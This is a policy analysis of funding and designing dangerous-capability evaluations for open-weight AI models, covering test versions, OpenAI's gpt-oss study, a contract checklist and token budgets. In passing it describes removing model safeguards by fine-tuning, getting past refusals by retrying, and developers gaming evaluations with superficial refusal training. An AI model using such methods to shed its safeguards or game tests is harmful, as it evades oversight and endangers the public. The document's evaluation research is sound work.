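# Paying for the evaluation of open-weight AI models

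## What open-weight models are and why nobody has to pay for testing them

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Amazon released one such model, Ergo, on 1 December (Amazon, 2026). *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable ones are Chinese. Examples include GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, keeps the weights private, and users reach the model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. As *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains, many developers publish the weights but withhold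 the training data and code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but could not rebuild it.

Running a trained model is called inference. Models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and sellers of inference usually charge by the million tokens. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a set of programming problems scored by how many the model solves. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could substantially help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or could act harmfully by itself. Many of these tests now involve agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps.

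In July 2026, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The study placed agents in a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines and measured how far each got through a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, which at advertised prices cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. A single run is therefore cheap, and the expense comes from the repetitions, the number of different tasks and the specialists who build the networks.

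### What changes when the weights are out

Developers use safeguards to stop closed models from helping with harm. They train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what goes in and comes out, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. Publishing a model's weights undoes most of this. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs the model can switch the filters off. Trained refusals last only until somebody fine-tunes the model, that is, trains it further on a small set of new examples. People have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and it can take minutes, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed in this way about making poliovirus, and it answered. When DeepSeek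 V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, UK AISI got past the refusal without fine-tuning, by trying again a few times. Licence terms are a weak substitute for safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly forbade.

A developer also cannot take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues compare OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model, with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm, and the company went back to an earlier version. Gpt-oss-120b reached more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. OpenAI could stop offering the file, but it cannot withdraw existing copies.

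The developer also can't see what people do with the model. No central service logs the requests, so nobody can ban a user or count the misuse, and researchers struggle to learn even how widely a model has spread. The developer of a closed model who skips a test may still discover the problem in its own logs. Finding problems in an open-weight model depends more on testing.

The timing of a test therefore matters a great deal. Before the developer publishes the weights, a bad result can still stop or delay the release, but only the developer and those it gives access to can run the test. Afterwards anyone can run it, but a bad result can only serve as a warning.

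Open-weight models still have considerable benefits. A company can host the model privately without sending data back to the provider, adapt it to its own work, and rely on a version that the provider cannot change or withdraw. Banks and retailers like the control over cost and data location, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). Price may matter most to smaller firms. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) includes a warning that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would do the most harm to British companies that cannot afford the fees of the largest American laboratories.

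Open weights also benefit research. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, examined 258 papers that needed access to weights and 137 that used closed models. Of the eight kinds of use they identified, five were impossible without the weights and two mostly required them. Researchers with closed models did little except send prompts and study the replies. When a developer retires a version of a closed model, nobody can replicate the findings that rest on it.

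Outside testing benefits in the same way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes clear that evaluators of closed models need access and the developer's permission. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour that would legally protect independent testers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its refusals to see what it can do without them, examine its internals and publish the findings without the developer's consent. But the tester may well lack money for the computing. Research funding is even scarcer for inference than for training, according to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025).

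### Test results as a public good

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and the supplier cannot exclude people who don't pay. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) applies the idea to benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Whoever builds a good benchmark pays for expert time and checking, while much of the benefit goes to researchers, regulators, businesses and the public. The paper's argument is about building tests, but it applies at least as well to published results.

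Suppose a thorough evaluation of a new open-weight model costs $500,000, and the results are worth $10 million, spread evenly over 100 beneficiaries. The evaluation is worth twenty times its cost, but each beneficiary gains only $100,000, so any one of them that paid the whole bill would lose $400,000. If all 100 shared the cost, each would pay $5,000 for a benefit of $100,000, but each would do better still by letting the other 99 pay. A smaller group has the same problem. Six members could pay about $83,000 each and come out about $17,000 ahead, but a member who left would get the full $100,000 for free if the other five, who would then only break even, still went ahead.

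Esposito and Zhang express this through a fraction α, the share of the total value that the payer itself captures. In the example α is 1 per cent, and a lone payer would need 5 per cent ($500,000 out of $10 million) to break even. In their model, a private payer can choose how much to spend, and it keeps investing until one more dollar of testing brings it one dollar of benefit. If α is 10 per cent, it stops when one more dollar would still bring society ten dollars of benefit. The model therefore predicts little testing rather than none, which seems closer to how developers behave.

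The example depends heavily on the benefits being spread evenly. If one company stood to gain $600,000, it would pay for the test itself and everyone else would benefit for free, so it makes sense to look for large beneficiaries. An evaluator could also sell its results privately, and five customers at $100,000 each would cover the cost. But anyone else can test the same weights and publish what they find. Much of the value of a dangerous-capability evaluation also goes to people who aren't anyone's customers in this market, such as the patients of a hospital that a cyberattack shuts down.

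### Who might pay, and why each may hold back

| Possible payer | What it would gain | Why it may hold back | What it can do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trust, and scores to advertise | Earns little from copies that others run; a test can delay the release | Fix the model or withhold it, but only before release |
| Hosting company | Reassured business customers | Rivals sell the same model and can quote the same result | Drop the model or add filters on its own service |
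| Business user | A better choice of model | Cares mainly about its own tasks | Choose another model |
| Government | Safety of its citizens, time to prepare | Other countries benefit without paying; foreign developers may not cooperate | Warn defenders, restrict use at home |
| Philanthropy | Progress on its mission | Limited funds, and a bill that returns with each new model | Publish, fund countermeasures |
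| University | Publications, training for students | Little grant money for inference | Publish |

The developer is the obvious candidate to pay for testing, because it can still hold the model back. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes. Without such a duty, developers have little incentive to pay. They may gain little from releasing weights at all, according to *Open Weight Durability* (2026), a researcher's blog post, because most models are now much alike and work with the same software. If a release earns little, spending half a million dollars to study its dangers is hard to justify to investors.

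Competition makes this worse. OpenAI assessed gpt-oss for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* OpenAI bore the cost of its assessment, but the public got much less protection than OpenAI had paid for. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 through April 2026 against four approaches they propose. One family met all four, and most met none. Developers do pay for tests that help them win customers. Amazon launched Ergo with scores on a dozen benchmarks of coding, research and office work, mostly from its own runs.

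Hosting companies run open-weight models on their servers and sell the inference. Few companies do this, so a large host might well capture more than 1 per cent of a test's value, and a clean result would reassure its business customers. But its competitors serve the same weights and would benefit equally. If one host turns a user away, the user can also go to another or run the model privately.

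A bank that builds on an open-weight model wants to know whether the model handles the bank's documents reliably, and it can check that without buying a full evaluation. It relies on published scores for everything else, because model quality is what Dave and colleagues call a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot judge it directly. The bank's choice of model hardly depends on whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

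Governments take more of the benefit of testing into account than anyone else does, because the people at risk are their own citizens. UK AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability, and it treats that gap as time for defenders to prepare. Chatham House considers the capacity to evaluate models more important than where they come from. But testing also benefits other countries, so each government is tempted to leave the work to another.

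Cooperation is also uneven. In early August, Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the voluntary American framework for testing models before release left out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen because it depends on developers who choose to cooperate. Later that month, PYMNTS relayed a report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier.

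A philanthropic foundation can make everybody's benefit its own goal, so it has less incentive to free ride. But it has to keep paying, because a grant for one evaluation doesn't cover the next release. Tests also become less able to distinguish between models as the models improve, and Esposito and Zhang argue that replacing the hardest questions gets steeply more expensive.

Universities are interested in testing open-weight models. Nearly 90 per cent of the open-model papers that Miller and colleagues studied had academic authors. Universities gain publications from this work and usually have no model to sell. But they are short of money for inference, and another likely obstacle is that journals reward new methods, so researchers have less reason to run existing tests on new models.

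### Why a closed developer pays more readily

The developer of a closed model earns money whenever somebody uses it, and can spread the cost of testing over those sales. Open-weight developers cannot count on this income. When UK AISI tested their models, it did not buy the inference from them, so the evaluation presumably brought them no revenue either. A closed developer also has its name on the service that gives a harmful answer. And because it can patch or withdraw the model, it can still act on a bad test result long after release.

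Outsiders also want access that only the developer can grant. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, testers who are neither the developer nor its customers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published principles it wants these evaluators to follow, including allowing time to fix findings before publication. Such arrangements can work. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems in unreleased models that the developers then fixed, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

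Accepting money and access from the developer has drawbacks, however. Dave and colleagues observe that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when the companies they test pay them. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a company's incentive to steer a test towards its own strengths grows with the stakes of the score. Evaluators of published weights can avoid both problems if someone else pays. An open-weight developer can also offer early access, but only until release. After that, evaluators need nothing from the developer, and it has lost its best means of getting outsiders to test the model on its preferred terms.

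## Deciding what an evaluation of an open-weight model must cover

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, compress it, merge it with another model or connect it to a web browser, and how dangerous it is depends on what they change. Somebody paying for a dangerous-capability evaluation therefore needs to know what a user could turn the model into. With a closed model, an evaluator can reasonably test the form the developer sells, because customers can get little else.

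Most of these changes are made for benign reasons. Miller and colleagues found that researchers train open models further to widen their knowledge, compress them to make them more efficient, and combine several into one. But Casper and colleagues note that even benign training can weaken a model's refusals. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper puts the number of open-weight models with deliberately removed safeguards at 7,000.

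Testing an open-weight model with prompts alone is not enough. Che, Casper and colleagues, in *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities*, point out that the behaviour a tester draws out with prompts gives only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. If none of 1,000 prompts produces a harmful answer, the tester still knows very little about how the model would behave after an afternoon of retraining. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may use superficial safeguards to game tests that cover only the released version. For example, a developer could get a good result by training the model to refuse the kinds of question that testers ask, while leaving its knowledge intact.

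### The versions to test

| Version | What a test of it can reveal | What it adds to the work |
|---|---|---|
| As released | What most users get; a baseline for the other versions | One full set of tests, with a count of refusals |
| Safeguards removed | What the model can do once it stops refusing | Making and checking a modified copy, then repeating the dangerous-capability tests |
| Further trained on harmful material | Whether a determined user could add abilities that the release lacks | Specialist data and staff, computing for training, many attempts, secure storage |
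| Compressed | What people can run on cheaper hardware | Repeating selected tests at each level of compression |
| Equipped with tools | What the model can do as an agent | Building and debugging the surrounding software; much longer runs |

Specifying that a model be evaluated "as released" still leaves open how it is hosted. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a comparison in which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b through several hosting companies. Scores on a mathematics exam, averaged over 32 runs, varied by a surprising amount between hosts. An evaluator who rents inference may therefore measure the effects of the host's settings along with the model's performance.

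Evaluators need to separately check a copy of the model with its safeguards removed before they rely on it. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines models that developers have trained to comply with every request. Some still refused at times, and most were sycophantic, incoherent in character and hard to steer. If such a copy fails a biology test, the cause may be a leftover refusal or damage from the retraining. An evaluator who records the failure as inability could understate the risk.

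Further training on harmful material can teach a model new things as well as remove its refusals. It is also the kind of modification with no natural point at which to stop testing. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried 40 settings for each of nine kinds of modification, or 360 attempts per model and 7,560 across the 21 models in their main comparison. Casper and colleagues say one attempt may cost only tens of dollars, but they consider exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive. The evaluator therefore has to stop somewhere, and another evaluator who continued longer might get a worse result from the same weights.

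Compression means storing each weight less precisely. Developers commonly use 16 bits per weight, and users often cut this to 8 or 4. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits, 405 at 8 and 203 at 4. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold only the compressed versions. Compression may make the model less capable. It can also impair safety, and Casper and colleagues include it among the modifications that testers have so far neglected. Testing compressed versions soon adds many runs. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias, covers eight open-weight models at three levels of precision, which makes 24 copies.

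Tools matter because a model can look up what it doesn't know. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment with a model whose developers had kept material on biological threats out of its training. It still answered questions on the subject when the researchers supplied a text that contained the answers. A model like this would look safe in a closed-book test and much less safe with a browser. In cybersecurity, an evaluation mostly needs to measure what a model can do with tools, which a quiz on security knowledge would not reveal. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from October 2026 that GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

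Testing every combination would be wasteful. Three sets of weights (as released, safeguards removed, further trained), three levels of precision and a choice of tools or no tools make 18 configurations. Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* summarises a framework for deciding whether an evaluation justifies its burden in computing, effort and disruption. The first condition is that the evaluation provides meaningful information, and most of the 18 would probably not meet it. A smaller plan needs only five configurations. It tests the three sets of weights with tools, then a compressed copy of the most dangerous set, and runs the released version once without tools so that readers can compare it with published scores. This plan could miss some interactions, such as a weakness that appears only in one compressed version, but that matters less once the evaluator has tested a copy with no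 safeguards left to weaken.

### How much the released version can hide

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to put a number on the difference that safeguards make. A direct measurement would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers. The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI, knew of no such collection and thought that publishing one could itself be dangerous. They measured two things separately instead and multiplied them:

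effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions × rate of compliance with dangerous requests

The accuracy comes from nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. These questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate comes from 1,111 open-ended requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The safety gap is how much the product of accuracy and compliance rate rises when somebody removes the model's safeguards.

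Dombrowski and colleagues applied this to two families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from around 55 per cent for the smallest model to about 85 per cent for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Removing them did raise compliance, from under 5 per cent in most of the original models to as much as 95 per cent. Suppose compliance rises from 5 to 95 per cent in both the smallest and the largest Llama model. The smallest model's score then rises from 0.03 to 0.52, a gap of about 0.50, and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81, a gap of about 0.77. The gap widens with size because the larger model is more accurate, a difference that barely showed in the scores while the safeguards kept compliance low.

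The most useful result for a funder may be that larger unmodified models scored about the same as smaller ones, because refusals improved along with knowledge. A funder who paid only for tests of the released versions would have seen no trend.

The measure is rough, though. A model with no relevant knowledge would get 25 per cent of four-option questions right by guessing, so with 95 per cent compliance it would still score 0.24. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product overestimates the danger if a model does worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless substitutes. One of their two removal techniques also lowered the quality of answers to trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the multiple-choice scores did not clearly show this. The models with the widest gap are also the hardest for an outsider to test. With eight H100s, Dombrowski and colleagues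 could not use the toolkit to modify the 405-billion-parameter model and had to retrain a compressed copy separately.

The models in that study are now old, but a later measurement by Hossain and colleagues supports its main point. They could get each of their 21 models to comply with harmful requests while it kept at least 90 per cent of its original score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Five of these models had defences that researchers had added to prevent such modification. Without the 90 per cent condition, some modified models looked very harmful because they were willing to answer, even though they had lost much of the ability that would make their answers useful.

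Both studies make a good case for testing modified copies, but they are not much help in judging how dangerous a current model would be. Hossain and colleagues limited their main comparison to models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested some larger ones, of up to 70 billion, separately. Neither study measured anything like the exploit-writing that Epoch AI reported.

### What developers report having tested

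In a May 2026 RAND review, Paskov and colleagues argue that evaluators designed their existing practices largely for closed models and so miss risks specific to open weights. They propose four remedies, which they call "proportional evaluation" approaches and number PE1 to PE4.

The one family in 37 that met all four was probably OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper, who also worked on the RAND review, had earlier examined the documentation of popular open-weight models with other colleagues. They chose the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, and read the technical report or model card for each one's most downloaded model. Six of the ten documents described some filtering of training data for safety, if only in a sentence or two. None mentioned training to make the model resist tampering. Only the gpt-oss document reported tests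 of deliberately modified versions of the model. But the download figures date from October 2025, so a family released in the following six months could be the one that met all four.

Published documents are an imperfect record of what developers do. Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" in their tables doesn't mean that a developer did nothing. Meta, for example, stated that it had assessed Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that it reported neither the methods nor the results. Tests that outsiders run after release may be missing from the developer's documents. Counting what documents mention can also overstate how well a developer tested its model, since it can devote a whole section to a weak test.

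These reviews also don't show that money is the obstacle. Casper and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the lack of reporting: developers don't use the techniques, they use them without documenting it, or effective techniques don't exist yet. Cost could explain the first. The second comes from secrecy or indifference, which a grant for more testing would not fix. A funder would do well to ask the developer what tests it has already run before paying for anything, although an unpublished result that nobody can check is of limited use to the public.

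### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) is the best available example of a developer testing what others could turn its model into. Before gpt-oss was released in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, an approach they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text.

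They then found that the modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below "High", the level of dangerous capability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. Compared with other open-weight models, it increased biological capability slightly at most. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that existing open models came close to the modified version on most tests, and that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that this version had not reached High. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

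Comparison with other open models is a somewhat doubtful standard for release. It usefully measures how much danger one more model adds, but small increases can accumulate. If ten developers in turn each release a model 5 per cent more capable than the best one available, the last will be 63 per cent more capable than the starting point, though no single release advanced the frontier by much. A fixed threshold avoids this problem because it does not rise with each release.

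The comparison with o3 is closer to a fixed threshold, but it depends on how clearly o3 itself was below High. METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator that reviewed the study's methods, noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in laboratory procedures. An early version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. O3 also fell short of experts on a newer troubleshooting test, which supports placing it below High, but that placement still depended heavily on one or two tests.

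METR's review was useful but narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that its staff could carry out within 14 business days with data they could obtain. METR made 17, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. By METR's tally, OpenAI implemented five of the seven on elicitation (the effort put into getting a model's best performance) but only two of the six for additional tests. METR did not judge whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The study also assumed an attacker with limited resources. It left out, for instance, a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the result.

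OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High biological and chemical capability but did not disclose them. Outsiders can see that the modified model scored below o3, but not how far either model was from the thresholds. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its text to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI had METR remove one reference to an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

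An outside group could repeat most of this on the published weights, provided it had people who can do this kind of training.

### A checklist for the contract

A funder could attach the following terms to an evaluation contract, adjusting the numbers to the budget.

1. The contract identifies the exact weights by version and checksum (a short code computed from the file, which changes if the file does), along with the precision, the software and the hardware or hosting company.
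2. It lists which versions the evaluator will test, in what order, and gives a reason for each one left out. By default these are the model as released, with safeguards removed, further trained on harmful material, compressed, and equipped with tools.
3. It describes the attacker that the evaluator assumes: how much computing, what expertise, what data, and whether a well-funded company counts.
4. It sets the number of attempts at modifying the model and the effort to spend on tools and prompts. The evaluator reports how many attempts it made as well as the best result.
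5. The evaluator checks each modified copy on harmless tasks and reports any loss of ability. It counts refusals separately from wrong answers.
6. The evaluator runs comparison models under the same conditions, including at least one closed model and one existing open-weight model. If the budget allows, it also modifies the open-weight one.
7. Before the first run, the evaluator writes down which results would be cause for concern and gives the funder a dated copy. At least one threshold is fixed, so that it doesn't move with each new release.
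8. The evaluator keeps complete logs, and the budget includes a reserve for repeating tests that turn out to be faulty.
9. Outside reviewers see the plan while there is still time for substantial changes. The evaluator answers each recommendation in writing, including those it rejects.
10. The contract names everyone who may delay or redact the report, on what grounds and for how long. Reassuring results come out on the same terms as alarming ones. Details that would help an attacker stay private.
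11. Only named staff may hold the modified copies and the harmful training data. The contract sets a date for deleting them, or says who keeps them and why.
12. The parties agree on what would trigger a new round of tests, such as an updated release, much better agent software or a new method of modification. They also agree on who pays for it.

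## Setting the inference budget: how many tokens a fair test needs

An evaluation contract also has to state how long the agent may work on each task. Evaluators usually cap test-time compute, the computation a model uses on one task, and measure it in tokens. An agent that hits the cap fails the task even if it was one step from finishing. A higher cap can therefore raise the same model's score, but it also makes every failed attempt more expensive.

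### Why a score is a curve

Suppose an agent gets five tasks and up to 50 million tokens for each. It solves four of them, after 400,000, 3 million, 12 million and 40 million tokens, and does not solve the fifth. A cap of 1 million tokens would have given a score of 20 per cent, 10 million 40 per cent, 20 million 60 per cent and 50 million 80 per cent. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of its research from mid-2026, calls the line through such scores a capability curve. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. In this example, the model may be unable to solve the fifth task, or it may need 60 million tokens to do so.

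The evaluator doesn't need a separate run for each cap. One run at the highest cap gives the whole curve, provided the software records how many tokens the agent had used at each success. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind much of UK AISI's summary, drew their curves this way:

S(t) = share of attempts that have succeeded by the time they have used t tokens

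For tasks with partial credit, they counted the best answer so far. The resulting curve can never fall, and it somewhat overstates the model's performance because it assumes that somebody will recognise the best answer. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, models sometimes reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The assumption is safer in hacking, where a working attack is easy to recognise.

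Two caps of the same size may also allow different amounts of use, because tokens can be counted differently. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) sets a cap of 5 million tokens, but counts each output token as two and each cached input token (text that the server has already processed) as a tenth. Agents reread their own history at every step, so cached input can make up most of the total. A run with 20 million cached tokens, 1 million new input tokens and 1 million output tokens exactly reaches this cap. If every token counted as one, the same run would total 22 million.

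### How far UK AISI's scores rose

In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported a joint study with the security company Irregular. Each organisation ran some of its private cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps. Both used some form of compaction, in which software condenses the agent's earlier work so that the agent can continue after its memory fills up.

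The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8 per cent of UK AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If going from 2 to 4 million tokens adds four points, going from 25 to 50 million also adds about four, but takes 25 million extra tokens instead of 2 million. UK AISI cautions that it had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely and could not fully separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, the software around it.

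McFadyen and colleagues then looked beyond cybersecurity, running six closed models on five public benchmarks. The agent made five attempts at each task with feedback on whether each answer was correct, and five without. The table shows the average gain from raising the cap above the top of the range that published tests typically use. The last column compares one long attempt with ten short ones that use the same total number of tokens.

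| Benchmark | Typical cap (tokens) | Cap in the study | Gain, in points | Success with one long attempt → ten short ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 66% → 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67% → 70% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 63% → 65% |
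| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 42% → 61% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50% → 78% |

The table shows smaller gains on software than UK AISI's summary, which reports that scores on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25 per cent between 1 and 10 million tokens. This is mostly because the summary starts from 1 million tokens, near the bottom of the typical range for these benchmarks, while the table starts from the top of that range. Raising the budget to 10 million would therefore help an evaluator who stops at 1 million a lot, but would add little for one who already allows 7 million on TerminalBench. It is unclear from the summary whether the 25 per cent is relative or in percentage points. The gains on mathematics and expert questions varied widely between models, and the mathematics result comes from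 only 12 problems.

On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. UK AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or trying an exploit. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes diminishing returns and an eventual plateau as the general pattern. UK AISI's logarithmic curves also show diminishing returns, but whether they flatten within an affordable budget depends on the task, so an evaluator can't assume that a token cap set for medical questions will be enough for hacking.

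Cyber ranges, simulated networks like the corporate one in UK AISI's July study, need the largest budgets. No model finished that study's 20-hour attack, The Last Ones, with a cap below 30 million tokens. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models and found that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved progress by up to 59 per cent, with no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues later found that two of five models levelled off on The Last Ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably did so because it was too weak to go further, and the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview because it had completed most of the steps. A plateau therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model is harmless.

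These results come from closed models. Open-weight models are only months behind on cyber tasks, so they will probably show similar curves after a short delay. UK AISI found that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones. If open-weight models resemble slightly older closed ones in this respect, a low token cap would understate what they can do and make them look closer to the frontier than they are.

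### One long attempt or ten short ones

An evaluator with 100 million tokens for a task can give them all to one agent or give ten agents 10 million each. A long attempt gives the agent room to explore, notice mistakes and recover. Separate attempts help when success depends on an early guess that an agent rarely revisits. If each short attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But if the task needs 30 million tokens, as The Last Ones did, all ten attempts will fail.

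In the table, ten short attempts overtook one long attempt at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Fresh attempts helped a lot on HealthBench, where giving a single attempt more tokens barely improved the results. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

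A dangerous-capability evaluation should use several attempts, each long enough to finish the task. A report that gives only the total token budget doesn't show how many tokens each attempt could use.

### Time horizons depend on the cap

Evaluators often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the usual method. Evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the agent's results, with the predicted chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 80 per cent.

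When UK AISI raised the cap on its narrow cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated 80 per cent horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. A low cap cuts off the longest tasks first, so it lowers the horizon more than it lowers the average score.

The cap also affects how fast progress appears. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every 4 months at the lower cap, for example, they would double every 2.5 months at the higher one. A government that relied on the lower cap would think it had more time to prepare than it did.

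The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it is an extrapolation. The longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). In the same post, UK AISI defended its cap of 2.5 million tokens as a way to keep results comparable over time. It wrote that without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. That is a good reason to keep a low cap for tracking trends, but not for judging how dangerous a model is. METR has also needed more long tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number that take 8 hours or more from 14 to 31.

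### Estimating tokens from human time

Longer tasks for humans also take agents more tokens. UK AISI compared the two for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, using the cheapest successful run that it had for each. It found a power law:

tokens needed = constant × (human hours)ᵃ, with a between roughly 0.7 and 1.0

A 40-hour task needs 40 times the tokens of a one-hour task if the exponent is 1.0, and about 13 times as many if it is 0.7 (40^0.7 ≈ 13.2).

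UK AISI illustrates the law by saying that a one-minute task costs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and week-long work billions. These figures rise much faster than the law predicts. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times longer than a minute, so the law says token use should grow by a factor of between about 230 and 2,400, whereas going from thousands to billions is a factor of roughly a million. The figures fit the law only if the exponent is near the top of its range and a one-minute task takes at least 400,000 tokens, which is far more than "thousands" usually means.

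The technical literature doesn't yet settle the matter. McFadyen and colleagues cover how scores change with the budget. UK AISI's summary listed the work behind the power law as forthcoming and gave the law only in a footnote, without the constant. The illustrations are probably loosely rounded, so a funder should not budget from them.

The Last Ones offers a rough substitute for the missing constant. If 20 hours of human work takes 30 million tokens, the law gives the following.

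| Human time | Tokens if a = 0.7 | Tokens if a = 1.0 | UK AISI's illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 210,000 | 25,000 | thousands |
| 1 hour | 3.7 million | 1.5 million | millions |
| 8 hours | 16 million | 12 million | |
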